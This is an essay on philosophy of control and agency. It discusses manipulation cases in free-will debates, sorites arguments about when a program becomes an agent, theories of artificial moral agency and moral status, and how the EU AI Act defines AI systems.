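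But serving someone's purpose isn't enough to make something a controller. Gravity serves the carpenter, in a loose sense, by closing the tilted gate, but it doesn't use information about the gate to steer it. A thermostat keeps correcting the temperature after the person who set it falls asleep. If the driver of the coasting car falls asleep, gravity will keep the car rolling downhill but won't keep it on the road.

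## If a program or a natural force steers a person, is anything in control of that person?

A driver who has fallen asleep no longer controls the coasting car. It is harder to say whether a driver is in control when the driver is awake and steering, but something else is steering the driver. Philosophers of free will have argued about such cases for decades, and one of their best-known arguments works much like the parity argument, except that it starts with a manipulated person instead of a stone and is about whether that person deserves blame.

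### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, describes a case in which Professor Plum murders White out of self-interest. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain activity at any time with a radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button, knowing that this will make his reasoning strongly egoistic and that he will then decide to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.

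Plum feels no irresistible urge. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, and he would have spared White if his reasons had been different in certain ways. Egoistic reasoning is in character for him, although he sometimes acts on moral reasons instead. Compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, have proposed conditions like these for responsibility. Pereboom thinks that Plum meets the conditions but still doesn't deserve blame.

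*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) summarises the three cases that follow. In the second, neuroscientists create Plum and program him in advance to reason egoistically much of the time. In the third, a rigorous upbringing has the same effect. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom asks for a "relevant and principled difference" between neighbouring cases that would explain why Plum might be responsible in the later case but not the earlier one. If there isn't one, ordinary people in a deterministic world don't deserve blame either.

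De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes a reply by Michael McKenna that runs the argument in reverse, starting from the fourth case. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible, and so should stay undecided. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, that person should stay undecided about the first case too. Frankfurt went further and held that how people came to be as they are makes no difference to how freely they act. Philosophers call these replies "hard-line". A "soft-line" reply accepts that the manipulated Plum isn't responsible and tries to identify the difference Pereboom asks for.

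### Can the past control anyone?

Dennett's view of control supplies one such difference. Dennett argues that the past doesn't control us because it can't monitor us and adjust to what we do. Yesterday's events helped cause today's, but nothing that happens today can affect them. The neuroscientists can watch Plum and press the button again, so they control him in the strong sense, unlike the ordinary causes of an ordinary murder.

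People also control themselves. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, points out that a choice made now can change the settings in the brain that determine a later choice. He compares a careless bridge player with a robotic doll that always plays its highest card. The player who thoughtlessly plays an ace would have played the six if something had brought it to mind, while the doll would have played the ace regardless. Dennett judges an ability by what would happen in slightly different circumstances. For example, a car going 60 miles an hour can go 80, but only if the driver presses the accelerator further.

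Pereboom accepts much of this, including that we would control our actions in robust ways even if determinism were true. But he thinks we would lack the control needed for "basic desert", which means deserving blame just for knowingly doing wrong, not because blame has good effects. Plum has a general ability to refrain from killing, but Pereboom asks whether Plum could have exercised it on this occasion, and suspects that many people will say no.

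So Pereboom can agree that the past controls nobody and still deny that anybody deserves blame. He and Dennett disagree about what desert requires, not about what controls Plum. Pereboom would keep blame as moral protest that protects people, repairs relationships and improves wrongdoers. He would detain dangerous criminals for the same reason we quarantine carriers of a serious disease. Dennett thinks normal adults can earn partial credit and blame, though not the "Ultimate" kind, which would require them to have created themselves.

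Dennett's answer about monitoring also has a gap. Todd's *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise* discusses Diana, a goddess invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Diana knows the laws and the complete present state of her deterministic world. She assembles a fertilised egg that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do exactly what she wants thirty years later. She never has to check on him, because she has already allowed for every disturbance. Engineers need feedback because they can't allow for every disturbance in advance. So Dennett should add that the past can't plan our actions either.

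In Todd's version, Diana wants Ernie to tell a lie, and when the time comes he is torn between lying and telling the truth. Todd imagines asking Diana whether she is worried. She isn't, and Todd takes her calm as a sign that Ernie isn't free to tell the truth. But her calm is only a sign, because Ernie would be no freer if she forgot her calculations and began to worry. If Todd is right, the conditions Diana put in place remove Ernie's freedom, and the same conditions could have come about without her.

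### Does it matter that someone is behind it?

Some soft-line replies hold that the manipulator makes the difference. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) compares several of them. Gideon Yaffe's is the closest to Dennett's idea of control. On his account, a manipulator who wants you to respond to reasons in a certain way will put you back on course if you stray. Someone who came to respond in the same way through bad luck could have strayed without anyone interfering. Yaffe allows that a robotic tutor without any intentions could also keep someone on course in this way.

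Robyn Repko Waller's account does not require monitoring. It holds that people deserve less blame for an act if someone else intended them to do it and brought it about by intervening, unless they arranged the intervention themselves. De Marco and Cyr object that this covers too much, because it implies that you are slightly less to blame for eating a chocolate bar if you ate it at a friend's suggestion.

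Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias take the source of an action to be the earlier cause that predicts it most dependably across different circumstances. Suppose Ernie has decided to steal something when he gets a text message saying that his sister has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets about the theft. In those circumstances his decision would not lead to a theft, but Diana's would, because she would have foreseen the message and designed him differently. Her decision is therefore the source of what he does.

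On bypassing views, responsibility depends instead on what happened to the victim. Mele describes Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and install those of a man who enjoys killing. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that this fits her values, and does it. On a bypassing view, Sally isn't responsible because the change bypassed her own capacities to assess and revise her values. Neither is Natalie, in whom a freak electromagnetic storm produces the same change. A view that requires a manipulator can excuse Sally but not Natalie. It can also excuse Ernie, but a bypassing view can't, because Diana had finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

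Bypassing alone can't be enough to excuse people, since low blood sugar and subliminal advertising also influence us in this way. De Marco's *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (2022) explains that Mele excuses an agent who meets a much longer list of conditions. The agent's long-held values must have ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. A sudden, radical change that the agent didn't consent to must have made it attractive. And the change must leave the agent either unable to do otherwise or able to do otherwise only because of the new values. Sally meets these conditions, but Pereboom's Plum may not, because he was often egoistic to begin with.

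Buckareff draws the line elsewhere, arguing that in the first case Plum doesn't even decide to kill White. Plum starts to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists' intentions guide the process from there. Buckareff compares this with an example in which a neurophysiologist reads someone's intentions and produces the matching movements in that person's body, so the person doesn't carry them out. A device programmed to interfere on its designer's behalf would have the same effect, unlike an implant that only replaces damaged tissue and lets Plum reach his own decisions.

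### A machine that nobody controls

If Plum's responsibility depends on whether someone manipulates him, replacing the neuroscientists with a natural force should restore it. Xiaofei Liu accepts this. In Liu's case, which De Marco quotes, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals sent out at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals shape his character and values and prompt particular thoughts, yet he thinks much as an ordinary person does and meets all the compatibilist conditions when he kills White.

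Liu sees no relevant difference between this Plum and anyone else whose character has natural causes, and concludes that Plum is responsible. According to Liu, defenders of bypassing views therefore face a dilemma. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world, and so give up compatibilism. If they hold him responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a manipulator sends the same signals, which is the hard-line reply they wanted to avoid.

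De Marco replies that the case doesn't specify how much the signals change Plum. If they suddenly make a gentle Plum find killing attractive, a bypassing view excuses him. It doesn't also excuse everyone else, because most people in a deterministic world never undergo such a change. If the signals affect Plum no more than a friend's provoking remark would, he is responsible, and it is easy to accept that he would be even if a manipulator had sent them. De Marco suggests that between these two cases, responsibility may decrease as the change grows.

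I think this defeats the dilemma as stated, because each half assumes a different strength of signal. A harder case is a manipulator who gives Plum thousands of weak nudges over a lifetime, none of which would excuse him by itself, until Plum kills White. De Marco replies that Plum kept control of each choice, and that advertisers already treat us somewhat like this, but concedes that people may have no clear judgement about such a case. On bypassing views, this case doesn't obviously differ from a lifetime of equally weak random signals, which will not satisfy someone who thinks the manipulator's plan matters.

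### Accidents and lucky surgeons

De Marco and Cyr's newer cases challenge manipulator-focused views with manipulators whose plans go wrong. In one, the psychologists change Sally so that she will kill George, and she also kills Henry, who saw her getting rid of the body. In another, they have the wrong address and change Sally instead of the person they meant to change. The psychologists intended neither result, so Waller's account doesn't reduce Sally's blame for either. But it is hard to believe that Sally is more to blame because the psychologists had the wrong address.

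Requiring the manipulator to be skilled doesn't help. A novice surgeon tries to make a kind woman murderous and succeeds by luck. Most of the later patients die, and the survivors develop odd traits, such as an obsession with petting penguins. The surgeon's decision poorly predicts what any patient will do, so on Deery and Nahmias's account the woman's own decision is the source of the murder, yet she seems no more responsible than Sally.

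In a useful pair of cases, Mac is driving a truck that carries a machine for changing people's values. He hits a rumble strip, and a coffee cup falls on the button while the machine is pointing at Claudia, who is on a passing bus. Her values change, and she kills a neighbour. In one version, Mac has never thought about Claudia. In the other, he was driving to her house to do the same thing to her deliberately. De Marco and Cyr argue that Deery and Nahmias's account makes Claudia's own decision the source of the killing in the first version and Mac's decision the source in the second, even though the cup, the signal and the effect on Claudia are the same in both.

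All these cases rely on readers sharing a judgement, and Deery and Nahmias cite experiments suggesting that people excuse victims less readily when the cause resembles a physical event. De Marco and Cyr reply that the main comparison is unfair because the stories differ in how much they change the man, as well as in whether anyone meant to change him. In one story, a drug makes a businessman desperate to kill. In the other, a nut falls into the coffee of a businessman who would already rather kill someone than be scalded. De Marco and Cyr conclude that bypassing views handle the new cases better, but they don't say which side is right, since bypassing views still give no grounds for excusing Ernie.

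### From a neuroscientist to a falling weight

A series of invented cases can show where control of Plum ends and whether his responsibility changes at the same point. The first is a variant of Pereboom's first case, the last resembles Mac's coffee cup, and the programs in between resemble Yaffe's robotic tutor and Buckareff's programmed device. In every case Plum starts out gentle, and the same pulse makes him ruthless enough to kill White. A single pulse has a 70 per cent chance of working on any given day.

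1. A neuroscientist sends a pulse, watches Plum's brain and, if he is still inclined to spare White, sends up to two more.
2. The neuroscientist leaves the job to an adaptive program, which does the same and tries other kinds of pulse if the usual one stops working.
3. A fixed program watches Plum and sends up to three pulses, but always of the same kind.
4. A timer sends one pulse at nine o'clock, whatever Plum is thinking.
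5. A weight slips off a shelf by accident, falls two metres and lands on the button.

If each pulse works or fails independently, the first three arrangements succeed 97 per cent of the time, because all three pulses fail only about 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The timer succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and so does the weight once it has fallen. If Plum then takes a medicine that cuts each pulse's chance of working to 10 per cent, the fixed program's success rate drops to 27 per cent, but the neuroscientist and the adaptive program can look for a pulse that still works.

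The fixed program fails the adaptation test for agency, but it still controls Plum in the strong sense, as a thermostat controls a room. It detects his state and steers him towards the state it is set to produce. The timer detects nothing about him, so this kind of control ends between the third step and the fourth. The neuroscientist who set the timer still has the kind of control a shooter has over where a bullet goes, but nobody has even that control in the case of the accidental weight.

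Gravity hardly controls Plum in the weak sense either. On the Moon, the weight would take nearly a second longer to fall. If it still landed hard enough to press the button, Plum would get the same pulse and make the same decision, only slightly later.

Responsibility doesn't follow the same pattern:

| Account | Neuroscientist or either program | Timer | Accidental weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaffe | Reduced | Reduced only if planning ahead counts as keeping Plum on course | Not reduced |
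| Waller | Reduced | Reduced | Not reduced |
| Mele | None | None | None |
| Pereboom | No basic desert | No basic desert | No basic desert |
| Frankfurt | Not reduced | Not reduced | Not reduced |

For Deery and Nahmias, the answer depends on how reliable each arrangement is, so a very reliable timer could be more of a source of a person's actions than an unreliable neuroscientist.

Only Yaffe's account could put a change in responsibility exactly where strong control ends, and there is good reason to doubt that it belongs there. On a day when the first pulse works, the fixed program and the timer do the same thing to Plum. They differ only in that the program would have sent another pulse if the first had failed. In a type of example that goes back to Frankfurt, a neuroscientist is ready to force someone's choice but never has to, because the person makes that choice unaided. Many philosophers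 think that the person is fully responsible, so readiness alone doesn't seem to excuse anyone. Yaffe could reply that readiness matters once the manipulator has intervened. But De Marco and Cyr point out that if a manipulator dies right after changing someone, the victim seems no more responsible than if the manipulator had lived to keep watch.

Waller's account puts the change at the last step, where the intention to make Plum a killer disappears. It can also make Plum's blame depend on whether a program is an agent. Pereboom holds that Plum would not be responsible even if the machine manipulating him had formed by chance, with no designer. If such a machine ran the adaptive program, and its goal counted as an intention, Waller's account would reduce Plum's blame. If it ran the fixed program, and that program counted only as a controller, the account would not reduce his blame, because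 there would be no intention, even though both machines had sent Plum the same pulse.

Mele's account avoids this result because it depends only on what the pulse did to Plum and whether he had agreed to it. I find that more convincing for a change this drastic, though it doesn't help with Ernie's case. It also lets us say that the fixed program controls Plum and the falling weight does not, without holding him more responsible when the weight causes the change. Under Waller's account, how the weight falls doesn't settle how much Plum is to blame. If the neuroscientist had hung it from a string above a lit candle, it would be another timer, and Plum would again be less to blame.

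## Does the line have to be sharp, and must one line serve every purpose?

The five arrangements for changing Plum were far enough apart to show where strong control ended, but the place is harder to find when the steps are smaller. A series of 1,000 working programs could start with a one-line program that runs a heater and end with a 1,000-line chess program, each one line longer than the last. Nobody can say which extra line produces an agent, but it doesn't follow that the programs at the two ends are essentially the same.

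### A heap of code

Arguments of this kind are more than two thousand years old. Philosophers call them sorites arguments, from the Greek word for a heap, and tradition credits the original to Eubulides of Miletus. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so no amount of sand is a heap. The version for programs goes like this:

1. The one-line heater program is not an agent.
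2. If a program in the series is not an agent, the program one line longer isn't an agent either.
3. So the 1,000-line chess program is not an agent.

Getting from the heater program to the chess program takes 999 uses of step 2. The argument also works backwards. If the chess program is an agent, and removing one line never destroys agency, then the heater program is an agent too. Anyone who thinks only the chess program is an agent must therefore reject step 2.

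Step 2 is less plausible for code than for sand. One grain does much the same as another, but a single line of code may be the only one that reads the thermometer. Without that line, a program can switch the heater only by the clock, so adding it can give the program strong control. Length is also a poor guide to sophistication. In the early 1980s, David Horne wrote a 672-byte chess program for a home computer, though it left out castling and a few other rules. The heating software for an office block can be far longer.

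An opponent of a sharp line can replace the jump at the thermometer with a series of small steps. Suppose a program decides every ten minutes whether to run the heater. It reads the thermometer for one decision in a thousand, or about once a week, and chooses at random the rest of the time. The next program reads it for two decisions in a thousand, and so on, until the last reads it every time. The first program barely affects the temperature and the last is an ordinary thermostat, but there is no obvious point in the series at which to start saying that a program "controls" the temperature.

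### Vague words and real differences

Philosophers disagree about what makes words like "heap" vague, but the best-known accounts all reject step 2.

On degree theories, a statement can be partly true. Suppose that "this program is an agent" rises evenly from completely false for the heater program to completely true for the chess program, so that each extra line adds 1/999. On a common rule, if Q is less true than P, "if P, then Q" falls short of complete truth by the difference. Each use of step 2 is then about 99.9 per cent true, which is why it seems reasonable. But the losses add up, and after 999 uses the conclusion can be completely false. An obvious objection is that nobody can say why the 500-line program should be an agent to degree 0.4995 and not 0.6. Agency also may not have a single scale, since one program may plan better while another needs less prompting.

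Under supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), a statement containing a vague word is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making the word exact. Suppose we could put the cut-off for "agent" anywhere between 200 and 700 lines without misusing the word. Then it is true that the heater program isn't an agent and that the chess program is, because both hold wherever we put the cut-off. "The 400-line program is an agent" is neither true nor false, because it holds for some cut-offs and not others. Step 2 fails for all of them. Oddly, it is true that some program in the series is the first agent, although it isn't true of any particular program that it is the first.

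Timothy Williamson defends the epistemic account in *Vagueness* (1994), on which there is an exact cut-off, perhaps at 412 lines, but we can't know where it is. Even a correct guess would be lucky, because people could easily have used the word slightly differently, which would have moved the cut-off to 413 without anyone noticing. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that our untidy use of a word could fix such an exact boundary. This is even harder to believe for "agent", since experts disagree about what the word requires.

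These accounts object to different parts of the parity argument. A degree theorist can reject premise 4, the claim that a difference of degree separates controllers from everything else only at some threshold. The other two accounts accept premise 4 but reject the demand that someone state the threshold before treating the stone and the chess program differently.

None of this proves that the chess program is an agent, because that verdict was built into each account from the start. One can also accept the sorites conclusion, as Peter Unger did for ordinary objects in *There Are No Ordinary Things* (1979), where he argued that there are no tables and no stones. Few defenders of parity would want to go that far, since their own argument requires that stones exist.

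### A dimension and a reason to care

A series of small steps can connect almost any two things. We could arrange objects by weight, from a falling stone to a thermostat, and learn nothing about control. "Tall" works without a cut-off because everyone knows it is about height, but people don't agree on what makes one thing more of an agent than another. Babcock and McShea's degrees of agency depend on layers of internal control, while other accounts measure learning or self-maintenance.

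So even though the sorites fails, proponents of the parity argument can still reasonably ask anyone who separates the chess program from the stone to name a difference between them and explain why it matters. Why it matters depends on what the line is for. An engineer choosing a part for a heating system wants to know whether it will correct errors. A court deciding on a punishment wants to know whether the accused understood what they were doing, and a vet wants to know whether an animal is in pain.

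### Who or what can be a moral agent?

Even a single purpose can lead to several lines. *Artificial Evil*, by Floridi and Sanders, starts from the traditional division between evils people cause, such as war and torture, and natural evils, such as earthquakes and floods. Harm from autonomous software doesn't fit easily into either class. Their later paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), therefore proposes a line that includes some software, along with animals and organisations.

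On this proposal, an agent is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It changes its state in response to a stimulus, can change its state without one, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, even if it has no feelings, beliefs or free will. A falling stone arguably counts as interactive, because it and the Earth pull on each other, but it isn't adaptable.

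Whether something meets the conditions depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it may face. Coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves, and an operator draws one at random to choose a move. After a loss, the operator removes the bead drawn from each box used in that game. After a draw, the operator adds one more bead of the colour drawn to each of those boxes, and after a win, three more. If the opening box starts with four beads for each of three moves, one win raises the chance of repeating that opening from 33 to 47 per cent.

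Someone who watches Menace play a single game doesn't see it adapt. Over a tournament, its way of choosing moves seems to change, so it counts as an agent. But someone who can see inside the boxes finds that the same instructions govern every change, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

This makes it too easy to create an agent by leaving something out of the description. If we leave out rainfall, a river rises without any stimulus. It also reshapes its own channels, and its floods can kill people. Floridi and Sanders would not want to call it a moral agent. They reply that some levels suit a given analysis better than others, so making the level explicit doesn't make every choice of level acceptable. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defends the general method and uses agenthood as one of its case studies. Their position is more cautious than that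 of Abel and colleagues, who call the choice of frame arbitrary, but it still requires an independent reason to include the rain.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* offers such a reason for software. It contrasts how a user and a designer would see a program that works from a table. If the program can't modify the table, the designer can see that it isn't a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects to the three conditions themselves, because an octopus's tentacles meet them too.

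In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) points out that tornadoes also operate without human help but aren't agents of any kind. For Véliz, a moral agent must be sentient, which means at least being able to feel pleasure and pain. A robot might carry someone's heavy shopping, but it doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so the person's struggle is only an instruction to it, not a reason to help. Véliz compares psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments but cannot appreciate morality because they lack moral emotion.

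Véliz adds that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. That contrast is weaker now that people can change what a language-model agent does by explaining in ordinary words why it should act differently. Véliz could answer that an explanation is just another input to a system that doesn't care about anything. But then the argument rests entirely on feeling, and responsiveness to reasons adds no separate support.

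Véliz also worries that, in practice, blaming algorithms will let the people who designed and deployed them escape blame. This is a good reason to keep holding those people responsible, but it doesn't show that only sentient things can be moral agents, since we can blame a company without excusing its managers.

Part of this dispute is about what the label is for. Floridi and Sanders call something morally accountable if it is the source of good or evil, and treat responsibility as a further question that involves intentions. This distinction helps someone who wants to find the program causing harm and switch it off. Véliz wants to know whom to blame, and thinks identifying a moral agent already means treating it as responsible.

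Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, look for reasons instead of feelings. They define an action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) give the example of a mosquito's bite, which only biology and chemistry explain, because it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito deliberated. A person's hiccup isn't an action either, but holding one's breath to stop it is.

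In an earlier version of the 2019 paper, Hooker (2018) describes a household robot that hasn't washed the dishes. Asked why, it says that its joints are starting to rust and a mechanic told it to avoid water. If it can routinely explain itself this way, its owner can reasonably regard it as an agent, even if the owner knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. The 2018 paper with Kim is more cautious about machines and treats the programmer as the agent.

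Hooker and Kim argue that an agent's reasons must be coherent, and that anyone who acts for a reason must accept that everyone with the same reason may do the same. Suppose someone lies because it is convenient. If everyone did that, nobody would believe them, and lying would stop working. Hooker and Kim conclude that the liar's reasons are incoherent, so the lie isn't an action. Their theory guarantees that a truly autonomous machine is ethical, but only because it doesn't count ordinary lies as actions. By similar reasoning, a selfish murder isn't an action either. Wherever we draw the line for moral agency, most wrongdoers should surely count as agents we can blame.

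List considers free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. To have free will, on List's account, an AI system must be an intentional agent, have alternatives to choose from, and control what it does. Control means that the system's beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. A committee member who raises an arm to vote yes controls the movement if the arm would have stayed down without that intention, and would still have gone up with it in slightly different circumstances.

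On this view, a system with deterministic circuits can still have alternatives. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one next step, while a coarser description, in terms of what the system believes and wants, leaves several open. The system has alternatives if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as choosing. List thinks we often need such an explanation for people but not for a thermostat or a chess computer, because a rule that takes each position to the next explains the chess computer just as well.

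That seems right for the thermostat but doubtful for the chess computer. The rule is short only if it says something like "go to the position with the best score", and List concedes in a footnote that such a rule may not eliminate the language of choice. Without the score, the rule becomes a table covering about 10⁴⁴ legal positions. List also suggests that a system could qualify if its complexity made other explanations practically infeasible. But infeasibility is vague, and it changes as people learn more about a system. Hooker's robot, by contrast, remains an agent however well its owner understands its program.

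Applying the four accounts to less familiar cases brings out how far apart they are:

| Account | Spam filter that learns from its user | Dog | Robot that explains its reasons but feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Moral agent, if the observer can't see its code | Moral agent | Moral agent, if it is also adaptable |
| Hooker and Kim | Not an agent | Depends on whether it acts for reasons | Agent |
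| Véliz | Not a moral agent | Sentient, but must also understand moral reasons | Not a moral agent |
| List | No free will, if a mechanical explanation is good enough | May have free will, but not moral agency | May have free will, but needs moral understanding to be responsible |

### Why control isn't what gives something moral status

Controlling a room's temperature doesn't give a thermostat moral status. Moral status doesn't require control, either. A patient who wakes during surgery but can't move because of a muscle relaxant controls nothing, yet the pain still matters. List likewise treats consciousness and free will as separate, since a being or system might have either one without the other.

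According to *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* (Köhler 2023), the orthodox view is that a thing has moral status only if it can have mental states or belongs to a kind that can. Supporters of this view disagree about whether the states required are consciousness, preferences or more advanced thought. But to decide whether a robot has moral status, they must all find out whether it has a mind, which is so difficult that some philosophers have looked for a way to avoid the question.

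John Danaher proposes that if a robot behaves roughly like something we agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status. Köhler tests this with a variant of the enormous table of chess replies. A person can encounter only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a lifetime, so in principle a chip could store a response to every possible sequence of them. A body controlled by that chip would behave just like the person. But Köhler thinks that if a boulder were about to crush one or the other, we should obviously save the person.

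Danaher can answer that "behaviour" includes what happens in the brain, which the list doesn't reproduce. Köhler then imagines that everyone on Earth acts as a single neuron, telephoning others according to a list of instructions, and that the whole network operates a robot body. Köhler notes that the world has far too few people for this. If you think the network has no mind, you will shut it down to save one human life, but you will find that choice much harder if someone convinces you that it has a mind. Köhler concludes that our judgements about moral status follow our judgements about minds. The cases are far-fetched, but they lend this conclusion some support, because the moral verdict changes with our view of the network's mind while its behaviour stays the same.

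Hooker disagrees in part. Duties to promote something's welfare don't obviously depend on whether it is an agent, and Hooker doubts that we owe such duties to machines as we normally conceive of them. But Hooker thinks agency creates other duties. On this view, if the household robot is autonomous, its owner may not lie to it for convenience or throw it away on a whim, and doing so could wrong the robot even if it feels nothing.

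Moral status may also need a sharper line than control does. Some philosophers argue that consciousness can't have borderline cases, because either there is something it is like to be a creature, however faint, or there isn't. Others, including Eric Schwitzgebel, reply that brains develop and evolve gradually, so consciousness probably has an indeterminate stage. If consciousness has no borderline cases, then in a series of ever more complex animals it begins at an exact point, even if nobody can find it, but the word "controls" would still be just as vague.

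### The European Union's definition of AI

Laws often draw a sharp line through a gradual change because people need to know which rules apply to them. In many countries people legally become adults at 18, although they mature gradually. The exact age is somewhat arbitrary, since 19 would also be a reasonable choice, but 3 would not be.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system by what it does, without using a number. The system must be machine-based, be designed to operate with some autonomy, and infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Inference is therefore the main feature that separates AI from other software. According to the Act's preamble, the definition shouldn't cover systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people, which excludes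 the one-line heater program.

In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition. They exclude some systems for mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (problem-solving by rules of thumb) and simple prediction. Their example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions without having learned from data. That program therefore falls on the same side of the line as the heater program, while one that learned chess from experience would normally fall on the other. The learning thermostat, which compares average temperature changes, is harder to place because it learns from data, but the guidelines also exclude systems that use only a very basic statistical rule, such as always predicting the historical average price.

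The guidelines seem inconsistent about what counts as inference. They classify as AI some systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts, including early programs for medical diagnosis. A classic chess program also draws conclusions from knowledge that people put into it, so it isn't obvious why choosing a move shouldn't count as inference if diagnosing a disease does.

Critics also object to how the guidelines treat linear and logistic regression, standard statistical methods for estimating how an outcome depends on other factors. Under the guidelines, such models can infer, but their use in established optimisation methods falls outside the definition because it doesn't go beyond basic data processing. Lenders have long used logistic regression to estimate whether applicants will repay a loan, and the Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.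 If a bank's regression model falls outside the definition, the bank doesn't have to follow the high-risk rules for it, even if a neural network would have refused the same applicants. The guidelines require each system to be assessed individually, so such a model could still count as an AI system, but this makes it harder to predict which models will.

The Act's choice is defensible if the aim is to regulate software whose workings are hard to trace, since an inspector can read a handwritten rule and ask its author to justify it. But the refusal matters more than the method to an applicant who is denied a loan. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, whether or not the software counts as AI.

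Other rules draw the line elsewhere. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has the capabilities that pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used in training more directly than the danger. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and movable goods in general, including thermostats, commercial chess programs and stones that are sold.

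### One parity argument or several?

A defender of parity may object that each line needs its own justification, which is true, but justifying several lines separately is easier than finding one difference that settles every question. Some of the lines also put the program and the stone on the same side. The stone, the thermostat and the classic chess program all fall outside the AI Act, and all three can fall under the product liability directive. If moral status requires a mind and none of the three has one, then none of them has moral status. The defender of parity can be right that we should treat them alike for these purposes, but that doesn't settle whether the thermostat controls a room.

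The greater danger is that people will choose the purpose after deciding on the verdict. Someone who dislikes calling thermostats agents can always invent a purpose for which they aren't. One safeguard is to state the purpose first and then test the line on cases that nobody had in mind when drawing it. A line that excludes regression does badly on this test if the purpose is to protect loan applicants, and better if it is to regulate software that nobody can read. Véliz's line does well if the purpose is to decide whom to punish, since punishing something that feels and values nothing is pointless. It would be a poor guide for an engineer looking for the part of a hospital's software that keeps giving patients the wrong dose.
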